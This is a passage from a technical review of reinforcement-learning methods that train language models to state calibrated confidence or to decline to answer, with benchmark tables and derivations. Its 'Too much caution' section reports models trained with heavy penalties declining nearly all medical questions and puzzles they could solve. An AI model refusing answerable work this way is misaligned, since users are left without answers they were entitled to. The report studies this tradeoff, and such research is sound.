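The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as difficult as the hardest in the AIME. The group also tested PPO's critic as a source of confidence that needs no special reward. The critic is a second network that predicts the reward a response will get. If the reward depends only on correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of the response estimates the chance that the answer is right.

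All rows except the last are for the four-billion-parameter model. This version of ECE smooths over confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, stated | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Correctness-only reward, stated | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| RLCR reward, stated | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
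| Log-score version, stated | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Correctness-only reward, critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, stated | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The RLCR reward greatly improved calibration, and accuracy was no lower than with the correctness-only reward. Its 3.4-point lead in accuracy may be due to chance, since the two rows with a correctness-only reward differ from each other by 2.6 points.

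The critic had the lowest ECE and Brier score, although it was not designed to measure confidence. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the critic in both years, while each method had the lower ECE in one year. But using the critic requires continuing to run a second network, and its estimates carried over less well to factual questions.

The group emphasizes that its small model beat GPT-5 on a measure called SNR gain, by 0.806 to 0.207. The 0.806 belongs to a variant that rates each step of its solution. The measure compares the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, with the ratio when the model always answers. This simplifies to

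ln(mean confidence in right answers / mean confidence in wrong answers).

The small model's confidence was about 2.2 times as high in its right answers as in its wrong ones, compared with 1.2 times for GPT-5. But GPT-5 solves many more of the problems, and averaged over all thresholds, it gave about 2.6 right answers for every wrong one, compared with 1.4 for the small model.

### Confidence for each step of a solution

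Declining to answer discards a whole solution even if only one step is doubtful. The ByteDance group therefore trained the model to state a confidence for each step, so that software could highlight the doubtful ones. The model first reasons privately, then writes its solution in steps, each with a numerical confidence and a short explanation.

The group combined the step confidences into one number for the whole solution and applied the RLCR reward to it, using only the final answer's correctness and no information about which steps were right. They compared multiplying all the confidences together with taking the lowest.

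The product would be appropriate if the steps failed independently and the answer was right only when every step was, but it can hide overconfidence. Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps, each with 80% confidence. The product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the penalty is only 0.01 even though the model was fairly sure of every step. With the minimum, the solution's confidence is 80% and the penalty is 0.64. To lower the overall confidence to 11%, the model has to give at least one step a confidence of 11%.

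The minimum doesn't show which step is at fault, since lowering the confidence in any step would reduce the penalty equally. The model presumably learns which steps are likely to be at fault from many solutions, because solutions with certain kinds of steps fail more often.

GPT-5 judged whether each step was right in the tests below, which again used BeyondAIME.

| Training | Steps right | AUROC for steps | ECE for steps | AUROC for whole solutions | ECE for whole solutions |
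|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8% | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Product | 49.7% | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Minimum | 53.7% | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

As expected, the minimum worked better for individual steps and the product for whole solutions. Both versions learned to rank steps from the final result alone, but their stated confidence was still poorly calibrated. The version trained with the minimum had a Brier score of 0.251 for its steps, about the same as if it had stated 54% for every step.

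The critic could not do this because it predicts whether the final answer will be right given the text so far. Its estimate therefore fell when the solution reached a contradiction, rather than at the earlier mistake that caused it.

### Reinforced hesitation

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate models, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. They first checked whether instructions alone would be enough by telling 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever declined to answer, although 6% to 36% of their answers were wrong. In one maths example, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned that the safest reply was "I don't know", then gave a wrong answer.

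On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o declined to answer 5% when no penalty was stated and 21% when a wrong answer lost 100 points. Together with the SimpleQA results, this suggests that models adjust somewhat to penalties when questions are hard, but not nearly enough.

Their training method, reinforced hesitation, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The model therefore does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). They trained Qwen3.5-4B this way on difficult competition maths, using five values of λ. For comparison, they trained one model with RLCR and discarded its answers when its stated confidence fell below the threshold. Reinforced hesitation is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a fixed penalty.

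| Penalty λ | Threshold | Reinforced hesitation: right | Wrong | Declined | RLCR with threshold: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% |

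A penalty of 1 nearly halved the share of wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Better formatting accounts for a small part of the drop in wrong answers, because badly formatted answers counted as wrong.

With perfectly calibrated confidence and the same answers, the two methods would make the same decisions. In practice, reinforced hesitation scored higher at every penalty above zero. The largest gap was at a penalty of 10, where reinforced hesitation scored about 35 points per 100 questions and RLCR scored about 17.

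The RLCR columns show one possible reason. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, so the model must rarely have stated a confidence in that range. Raising it to 91% then removed nearly half of the right answers. If the model stated 90% for most of these, a slightly lower threshold might have done much better. The comparison is also between five specialized models and one that can be used at any threshold.

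Mohamadi and colleagues tried to replace the five models with one by varying the penalty during training and stating it in the prompt. The single model declined to answer more often at higher penalties, but its rate of declining varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the five models. They note that a model that ignores the stated penalty is in effect trained with the average penalty, which was 3.6 here. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the model given the penalty in its prompt. Like the ByteDance group, they found that a model does not easily learn to follow a stated threshold.

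#### Too much caution

High penalties can make a model too cautious. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether. When trained with a penalty of 10, it declined to answer one puzzle 72% of the time, although the model trained without a penalty always solved that puzzle.

The models' choices of what to decline were still far from random. Mohamadi and colleagues took the maths problems that each model mostly declined and checked how often the model trained without a penalty answered them correctly. It got 34% right of those declined at a penalty of 1 and 75% of those declined at a penalty of 10. Both are below the thresholds for answering, 50% and 91%, so declining was the better choice on average.

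On medical questions, where the difficulty is mostly a lack of knowledge, models trained to be cautious answered too few questions to be of much use. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty of 5 got 87% right when it answered, but it answered only 7% of the questions. Its average score was less than 0.02 points per question, hardly better than the 0 it would get by always declining. Results were similar on a second medical dataset with much longer questions. With a penalty of 10, the model declined to answer more than 99% of the questions in both datasets.

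#### Passing questions on

When a model declines a question, another model can try it. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem first to the maths model trained with the highest penalty, then passed it to the model with the next lower penalty each time one declined. This method got 90.0% of problems right with an average of 1.6 responses per problem, compared with 91.1% for majority voting over 16 responses from the model trained without a penalty.

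Leaving out that last model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. This matches the accuracy of the model trained without a penalty, with far fewer mistakes. But the model trained with a penalty of 1 provided most of the benefit by itself, with 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent firm that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, in November 2025. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as 0. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule at a threshold of 50%. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it either answered wrongly or declined.

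Leading models differ widely in this rate. The lowest rate in an April 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 67%, with a main score of 43, one point behind the leader. These figures imply that it answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly, so it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on roughly 73% of the questions it did not get right.

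A model can have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters, has the lowest rate on the newer leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1, on the other hand, guessed often and still scored well.

Laboratories have published little about how they train their leading models to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that in December 2025 OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gave no numerical scores. Mohamadi and colleagues report that the reward functions behind frontier reasoning models are undocumented. The ByteDance group published its rewards, but only for experiments on a small open model.

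## Whether training for calibration costs accuracy, 2026

In several experiments published in 2026, RLCR produced less accurate models than a correctness-only reward did. A model that declines some questions gives up some right answers, but a model that answers every question and states its confidence has no such reason to become less accurate. By RLCR's theorem, accuracy need not fall, because the policy with the highest reward gives the likeliest answer and states that answer's true chance of being right. Ma and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because, for an overconfident model, the step that most improves accuracy makes calibration worse.

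### The argument for a conflict

Take a single question. Let R(y) be 1 if response y is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let φ(y) be the confidence that goes with it. Averaged over the responses the model might sample, its accuracy is A = E[R] and its mean confidence is C = E[φ]. A loss ℓ(C, A) measures miscalibration and grows with C whenever C is above A. The argument needs two assumptions:

- The model is overconfident, so C > A.
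- Right responses tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones, so Cov(R, φ) > 0.

Ma and colleagues then prove that the gradient for accuracy and the gradient for calibration have a negative inner product:

⟨∇A, ∇(−ℓ)⟩ = −(∂ℓ/∂C) · Cov(R, φ) < 0.

This inner product uses the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. A model becomes more accurate by moving probability towards correct responses. Those come with higher confidence, so mean confidence rises, whereas calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it.

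Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time, with 90% confidence in its right responses and 80% in its wrong ones. Its mean confidence is 84%. If training raises accuracy to 50% and changes nothing else, mean confidence rises to 85%.

But the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks, from 44 points to 35. The proposition misses this because its calibration gradient holds A fixed and only lets C change. With φ₁ and φ₀ as the mean confidence in right and wrong responses, the full gap is

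C − A = φ₀ − (1 − φ₁ + φ₀) · A.

The bracketed term is never negative, so raising A can't widen an overconfident model's gap. The conflict disappears once accuracy can vary on both sides of the comparison.

Even as it stands, the proposition does not contradict RLCR's theorem, because it describes a step from an overconfident model, while the theorem describes the optimum. At the optimum, C equals A, so for a smooth loss such as the squared gap, ∂ℓ/∂C and the inner product are both zero. Even when the inner product is negative, some step improves both accuracy and calibration unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The model in the example could raise its accuracy to 50% while lowering its confidence in wrong responses to 20%, which would bring mean confidence down to 55%.

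A conflict could still slow training. Since every experiment stops after a limited number of steps, slower learning would show up as lower accuracy.

### How one reward can disturb the solution

Unlike the objective in the proposition, the RLCR reward compares each response's confidence with that response's own outcome. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under a correctness-only reward. The Brier term therefore strengthens the incentive to answer correctly for a model that is sure of everything, and weakens it only when confidence is below 50%.

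Another possible problem is that GRPO gives the solution and the stated confidence the same advantage. When all eight rollouts for a hard question are wrong, a correctness-only reward produces no update. With RLCR, a rollout with a stated confidence of 10% scores higher than one with 30%, so GRPO reinforces its whole solution, even though both are equally wrong. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes these updates as large as any others. Much of this is presumably noise that averages out, but it would obscure the most useful signal on hard questions, where right answers are rare.

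### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), avoids sharing credit in this way. The model writes its solution, then a marker, then its confidence. The solution tokens get an advantage based only on correctness. The confidence tokens get their own advantage, based on the reward

−|q − T|, with T = λs + (1 − λ)a.

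Here a is the outcome for this answer, s is the share of right answers in its group, and λ is 0.5. If 6 of 8 answers are right, the target T is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

The table works through a group of four rollouts, using GRPO's division by the standard deviation throughout.

| Rollout | RLCR: all tokens | DCPO: solution tokens | DCPO: confidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
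| Right, 90% confidence | +1.25 | +1 | +0.73 |
| Right, 30% confidence | +0.53 | +1 | −0.52 |
| Wrong, 30% confidence | −0.36 | −1 | +1.15 |
| Wrong, 90% confidence | −1.43 | −1 | −1.36 |

RLCR gives a correct solution stated with 30% confidence less than half the credit it gives the same solution stated with 90% confidence. DCPO gives both the same credit, but it doesn't completely separate training for the solution from training for the confidence, because the same weights produce both.

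The mixed target is a compromise between a single grade and a success rate, both of which earlier groups had used as targets for supervised fine-tuning. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, which uses the same kind of target, an equal mix in groups of eight has 34% of the variance of a single grade. The cost is a pull towards the average for the question. With a squared error, the best confidence would be

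0.5625μ + 0.4375p,

where μ is the chance that this particular solution is right and p is the model's success rate on the question. A solution with a 90% chance, on a question the model gets right half the time, would therefore get 72.5%. Wang and colleagues prove that the targets for a question still average to p, so the errors cancel within each question.

### Why absolute error is not a proper score

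DCPO uses the absolute error instead of the squared error. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected absolute error is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

The slope, 1 − 2p, doesn't depend on q, so the best confidence is 0% or 100%, as with the simpler reward in *SaySelf*. The slope of the expected squared error is 2(q − p), which changes sign at q = p. Ma and colleagues derive the 1 − 2p slope themselves, as a step in a proof about noise.

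Mixing in the group's success rate reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the absolute error is smallest when the stated confidence equals the median target. When 60% of a group's answers are right and the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, the targets are 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the best confidence for every answer is 80%. At a success rate of 40%, it is 20%. Ma and colleagues also prove that separate training leads to calibrated confidence, but the proof assumes a strictly proper score, so it does not cover the reward they used.

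The damage may be small in mathematics, because models tend to solve a given problem either almost always or almost never. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per problem from Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, the set of maths problems that Ma and colleagues also trained on. The mixed target was exactly 0 or 1 for 61% of the responses, and for those responses the absolute error leads to the right confidence.

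### What separation achieved

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for about 120 steps with eight rollouts per problem. The averages below cover MATH-500 and two years each of the AIME and the easier AMC, both American math competitions. All the models stated their confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
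| DCPO, group's success rate as the only target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, the answer's own outcome as the only target | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO without separate optimization | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last row is the most direct evidence of interference, since dropping the separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE. Of the two rows with a single target, the one trained on single outcomes had the lower ECE, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests. Single outcomes should push confidence to the extremes, while the group's success rate should give roughly calibrated confidence even with an absolute error.

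DCPO's confidence scores also separated correct from incorrect answers better than RLCR's did, with an AUROC of 0.861 against 0.782 on MATH-500 and 0.914 against 0.823 on the 2024 AIME. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO's average accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 51.4% for the correctness-only reward and 48.2% for RLCR.

Two later reruns of DCPO produced similar results for accuracy but different results for calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports averages over three training runs per method. In mathematics, DCPO reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the correctness-only reward, but its ECE was slightly worse, at 0.217 compared with 0.199. RLCR had an ECE of 0.159. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, DCPO cut ECE from 0.315 to 0.122, while RLCR reached 0.145. All three papers started from Qwen3-8B and trained on DeepScaleR. Separate rewards seem to protect accuracy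 fairly reliably, but how well they calibrate the model depends on training details that nobody has identified.

### RLCR against correctness-only training

The table collects the comparisons between RLCR and a correctness-only reward, including the original one by Damani and colleagues.

| Source | Model and tests | Correctness-only | RLCR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
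| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, three maths sets | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Ma and colleagues, both models state confidence | Qwen3-8B, five maths sets | 57.4% | 56.5% | −0.9 |
| Ma and colleagues, only RLCR states confidence | Qwen3-8B, five maths sets | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, three code sets | 51.4% | 48.2% | −3.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, five maths sets | 64.3% | 59.8% | −4.5 |
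| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-8B, seven maths sets | 70.6% | 68.2% | −2.4 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-8B, four code sets | 58.1% | 55.3% | −2.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, eight maths sets | 64.16% | 65.33% | +1.17 |

Much of the accuracy gap comes from the prompt. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, asking the correctness-only model for its confidence lowered its accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%, and the untrained model's fell from 49.0% to 46.4%. A user who wants a confidence with every answer should compare the calibration-trained model's 56.5% with 57.4%, but a developer deciding whether to train for calibration at all should compare it with 60.4%, the correctness-only model's accuracy without the extra request. The same effect may explain part of the gaps on code and with the larger model. Damani and colleagues avoided it by asking their correctness-only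 model for its confidence only after it had answered.

Ma and colleagues emphasize the drop on the 2024 AIME, where the correctness-only model scored 40.0% and RLCR scored 32.8%. The AIME has 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. They sampled four answers to each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems. RLCR also lost 4.2 points on the 2025 AIME but gained between 1.6 and 3.0 points on the three other tests, including MATH-500, which has 500 problems. A plain average of the five benchmarks gives the two AIME exams 40% of the weight.

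Repeated training runs give a better estimate of noise. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, runs that differed only in their random seed typically varied by about one point. RLCR's losses of 2.4 and 2.8 points are around three times their standard errors, so they are probably real in that set-up, though three runs per method is not many. All the models were given the same instructions to analyse their uncertainty and state a confidence, so the prompt can't explain the losses.

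Wang and colleagues' gain of 1.17 points is harder to interpret, because a gain of this size can evidently arise without any reward for better answers. They also took a model that had finished correctness-only training and trained only its confidence, using the method from *Rewarding Doubt*. Its accuracy was 1.4 points higher than the correctness-only model's. On eight benchmarks outside mathematics, RLCR and correctness-only training had nearly the same accuracy, 43.96% and 43.88%.

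The losses in accuracy were mostly on hard problems. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, RLCR lowered accuracy by an average of 4.2 points on three years of the AIME and 1.1 points on the four easier maths sets. This fits the two mechanisms described above, which are both strongest when right answers are rare and confidence is low. But on problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME, the ByteDance group's four-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the RLCR reward than with a correctness-only reward.

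Model size may matter as well. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, RLCR gained 3.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.3 at four billion, with a single run at each size. Mohamadi and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model was also about equally accurate with either reward. None of these comparisons shows a loss, and the largest model in the table has the largest loss, but with so few runs this could easily be chance.

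I think RLCR can lower an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy by two or three points in mathematics and programming, but doesn't have to. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* also describes its own method, which reads confidence from token probabilities and beat the correctness-only reward on both accuracy and calibration. Training an RLCR model and a correctness-only model until both stop improving would show whether the loss is permanent or the RLCR model just learns more slowly.

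### Blockwise advantages

Pavlenko and colleagues separate the two goals much as DCPO does, but keep the Brier score. Their method, blockwise advantage estimation, computes a separate advantage for each block of a response. They focus on what to compare a confidence statement with, which DCPO does not address. All the solutions in a group start from the same question, so comparing them with the group's average is fair. The confidence statements follow different solutions, some right and some wrong, so the group's average is not a fair comparison for them.

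Suppose two right answers come with 90% and 70% confidence and two wrong ones with 60% and 80%. Their Brier rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.36 and −0.64, which average −0.275. Relative to this average, the 60% report gets a negative advantage, even though it was the better of the two reports on wrong answers. Pavlenko and colleagues therefore average the rewards for right and wrong answers separately, which gives advantages of +0.04 and −0.04 for the right answers and +0.14 and −0.14 for the wrong ones. The reward remains proper because whether an answer is right is already fixed when the model states its confidence. However, if a group contains only one right answer, its confidence has nothing to be compared with and gets an advantage of zero.

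The results below are for MATH-500. The standard errors for accuracy are about one point for the smaller model and half a point for the others.

| Model | RLCR: accuracy | ECE | Blockwise, separate averages: accuracy | ECE | Blockwise, group average: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 68.7% | 0.059 | 67.9% | 0.030 | 66.4% | 0.069 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 75.0% | 0.043 | 75.1% | 0.032 | 72.7% | 0.020 |
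| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 78.6% | 0.031 | 77.3% | 0.040 | 76.6% | 0.032 |

Separate advantages did not raise accuracy, as they should have if a shared reward were limiting RLCR's accuracy. One reason may be that these runs used 32 rollouts per problem and did not divide by the standard deviation, like Damani and colleagues' original experiments, where RLCR also reduced accuracy very little. Ma and colleagues used groups of eight and did divide by the standard deviation. Pavlenko and colleagues did not train a correctness-only model, so their results can't rule out that all three methods reduce accuracy.

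The two blockwise versions reward solutions identically and differ only in how they treat the confidence tokens, yet their accuracy differed by 2.4 points on the base model. Either the different treatment of confidence tokens affected the solutions through the shared weights, or accuracy varies that much between training runs.

Separate advantages were clearly more useful with the log score. When Pavlenko and colleagues put the log score into a single combined reward, training often produced a model that refused to answer and stated almost no confidence. The blockwise version avoided this but learned slowly. With it, the base model scored 69.7% on MATH-500 after 512 steps, compared with 75.1% for the Brier version, and 76.7% after 1,024 steps. Stopping at 512 steps would have made the log score appear to reduce accuracy.

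### Decision tasks

Some applications need only a choice from a short list, such as "safe" or "unsafe" in content moderation. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied this case with three Qwen3 models of up to eight billion parameters. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the decision, rather than using confidence stated by the model.

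They first investigated why a correctness-only reward leaves this probability near 1. They sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, and in about 95% or more of them the decision token had a probability above 0.99, so reinforcement learning had almost no uncertain decisions to reinforce. They then replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite label. The decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token still had a probability close to 1. The token apparently just matches the conclusion of the reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't fit the question.

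Their remedy leaves the usual GRPO reward on the reasoning and trains the decision token with cross-entropy. If the decision is right, the target is 100% on that label. If it is wrong, the target spreads the probability evenly over all K options, which keeps the token from contradicting the reasoning before it. For a decision with probability p of being right, the best value is therefore

p + (1 − p)/K.

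This is too high by design. With two options and an accuracy of 88%, a perfectly trained model would state 94%.

The table gives results on the two datasets used for training, a set of common-sense questions and OpenAI's moderation data.

| Model and test | Correctness-only: accuracy | ECE | With the added loss: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, common sense | 73.7% | 0.244 | 73.7% | 0.160 |
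| 4B, common sense | 81.8% | 0.170 | 79.2% | 0.129 |
| 8B, common sense | 83.8% | 0.148 | 82.4% | 0.106 |
| 1.7B, moderation | 87.8% | 0.122 | 88.6% | 0.087 |
| 4B, moderation | 89.0% | 0.110 | 89.6% | 0.071 |
| 8B, moderation | 88.8% | 0.107 | 88.5% | 0.071 |

Yaldiz and colleagues call the differences in accuracy marginal. That is fair for moderation but less so for common-sense questions, where accuracy fell by 2.7 and 1.4 points. Averaged over these and two further test sets, accuracy was 0.3 points higher than with the correctness-only reward. Most of the remaining calibration error on moderation may come from the target, since fitting it perfectly would still leave an ECE of 0.05 to 0.06.

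Supervised fine-tuning on the decision alone, without reasoning, gave a lower ECE on all six rows, between 0.035 and 0.088, but was less accurate than the correctness-only reward on all six, by 0.7 to 5.1 points. In this comparison, the more accurate models were the ones that wrote out their reasoning, which the supervised models never learned to do because the datasets contain only the final labels.

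## Why trained confidence settles on a few numbers, 2026

RLCR and its successors let a model state any confidence from 0% to 100%, yet the trained models mostly repeat a few numbers. In tests on maths problems, Wang and colleagues found that three values made up 68% of the confidence statements from a model trained with RLCR, and 81% from one trained with DCPO. They attribute this to the narrow range of numbers that models use before reinforcement learning begins, while *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* attributes it to sampling the confidence as text.

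### Bunching before and after training

Wang and colleagues took three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and sampled ten responses to each of a large set of maths problems. All three models mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, whether their answers were right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell as training went on, but AUROC did not rise, so the model became less confident on average without learning which answers deserved less confidence. Across eight responses to the same question, it gave only about five different confidence values. Training with DCPO produced the same pattern.

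RLCR looks better on the finished model's maths benchmarks, where average AUROC was 0.82, up from 0.72 before training. The training runs left out questions on which all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. Telling very easy questions from very hard ones raises AUROC, so this filtering may explain part of the difference between the training and benchmark results.

Even on the benchmarks, the trained model's confidence varied too little with difficulty. Its accuracy fell from 90.8% on MATH-500 to 51.8% on MinervaMath, a drop of 39.1 points before rounding, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7 points, to about 75%.

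Using only a few confidence values does little harm as long as one of them is close to the true probability of being correct. If a perfectly calibrated model rounded its confidence to the nearest 10%, its expected Brier score would rise by at most 0.05² = 0.0025. But if a model only ever says 90%, 95% or 100%, its closest option for an answer with a 40% chance of being correct is 90%, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected score for that answer.

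### Why rare numbers stay rare

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model samples. Wang and colleagues turn this into a bound on how fast the model can change. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states confidence cᵢ after a given response, uᵢ the average Brier reward for stating it, and J = Σ πᵢuᵢ the average over all the numbers. If fᵢ is the raw score behind πᵢ, the gradient has the same form as in *ConfTuner*:

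∂J/∂fᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

Suppose one number, k, has probability 1 − ε, and let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest uᵢ. The other numbers have a total probability of only ε, so they can pull J away from u_k by at most εΔ. The gradient for k is therefore no larger than εΔ. The gradients for all the other numbers add up to at most εΔ as well, which gives

Σ |∂J/∂fᵢ| ≤ 2εΔ.

Suppose a model says 95% in 98% of samples and 40% in the rest, for an answer whose true chance of being correct is 40%. The expected Brier score is 0.5425 for saying 95% and 0.24 for saying 40%, so the difference Δ is 0.3025 and the bound is 0.0121. The actual total is 0.0119. If the model said each number half the time, the total would be 0.151, about 13 times as large.

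The same problem occurs in the rollouts. If each of the eight responses in a group had these odds, all eight would state 95% in 85% of groups. Comparing those responses would not show whether stating 40% would have scored better.

The bound shows only that learning starts slowly. As the model states 40% more often, training reinforces it more strongly, so with long enough training the model should learn to use it. Wang and colleagues argue that this does not happen within a normal training run, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output less varied. The variety of confidence values did stay low throughout their runs.

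Skipping the questions that the model always failed may have contributed to the bunching, since low confidence earns the most reward on those. But it can't be the whole cause. Yang and colleagues' *Scaling with Confidence* uses a reward that adds a bonus for confidence on the right side of a threshold, and training with that reward on all the questions produced the strongest bunching of any method.

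### CalibSFT: a wider range to start from

Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses from Qwen3-8B to each of about 37,000 maths problems and replaced the confidence stated in each response with DCPO's target, a mix of success rate and outcome. Wrong answers then have targets from 0% to 49%, and right ones from 51% to 100%.

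Most of these targets were exactly 0% or 100%, so training on all of them would have made the model's stated confidence bunch at those two values instead. The researchers therefore drew 349 responses for each of the 100 possible targets.

The training loss has two equally weighted parts. The first trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and answer, using only correct responses. The second trains it to write the target confidence, using all responses. This trains the model to state low confidence after its own mistakes without training it to repeat them.

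Leaving out the wrong reasoning improved calibration, lowering ECE from 0.169 to 0.142 and raising AUROC from 0.767 to 0.799. It was meant to protect accuracy, but a version that imitated the wrong reasoning was just as accurate, at 58.5%. Averaging the loss separately over each part also mattered, because otherwise the few confidence tokens contribute little to the loss compared with thousands of reasoning tokens. Training on the confidence tokens alone reduced accuracy from the original model's 59.3% to 43.6%.

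In a smaller experiment, models fine-tuned with only the outcome as the target (0% or 100%) also had a much worse Brier score than models fine-tuned with the mixed target, 0.325 compared with 0.177. This supports Li and colleagues' theoretical argument that the usual fine-tuning loss, when applied to single grades, trains a model to write extreme numbers.

The table shows five kinds of reinforcement learning, each started from the ordinary model and, separately, from CalibSFT. CoCA, from *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), scores the stated confidence against the group's success rate. The figures are averages over eight maths benchmarks, and the last column gives the share of responses that used one of the three most common confidence values.

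| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Three most common values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% → 67.2% | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.144 → 0.128 | 68% → 21% |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 65.6% → 67.6% | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.155 → 0.129 | 92% → 24% |
| CoCA | 63.6% → 65.1% | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.163 → 0.161 | 77% → 30% |
| DCPO | 64.7% → 64.8% | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.147 → 0.128 | 81% → 42% |
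| Yang and colleagues | 65.6% → 66.2% | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.254 → 0.159 | 96% → 71% |

CalibSFT improved every average. Training RLCR and DCPO three more times each gave similar results, with AUROC varying by less than half a point between runs. Yang and colleagues' method uses a scale with only ten values, which limits the spread of its numbers.

Half of the balanced training data consists of wrong answers, and fine-tuning alone left the model far too doubtful on easy questions. On grade-school maths, the fine-tuned model got 94.6% right but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.31, which RLCR then reduced to 0.03.

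These results do not show whether the wider range itself helps, because CalibSFT also makes the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones before reinforcement learning begins. Without the balancing step, the fine-tuned model put 76% of its statements at the extremes, yet its AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.817 against 0.799. Running reinforcement learning from that model would have separated the two effects, but Wang and colleagues do not report doing this.

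The practical benefit is clearest when a user sets a limit on errors. The researchers chose confidence thresholds on half of the questions, with a statistical guarantee that at most 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong. On the other half, the RLCR model could answer 31% of the questions without CalibSFT and 63% with it. A model that ranked its answers perfectly could have answered 82%.

A second test passed low-confidence questions to a stronger model while limiting the loss of accuracy. With DCPO alone, 83% of questions had to be passed on whether the limit was one percentage point or two, presumably because the bunched confidence numbers left no usable threshold in between. After CalibSFT, the two-point limit required passing on only 33%.

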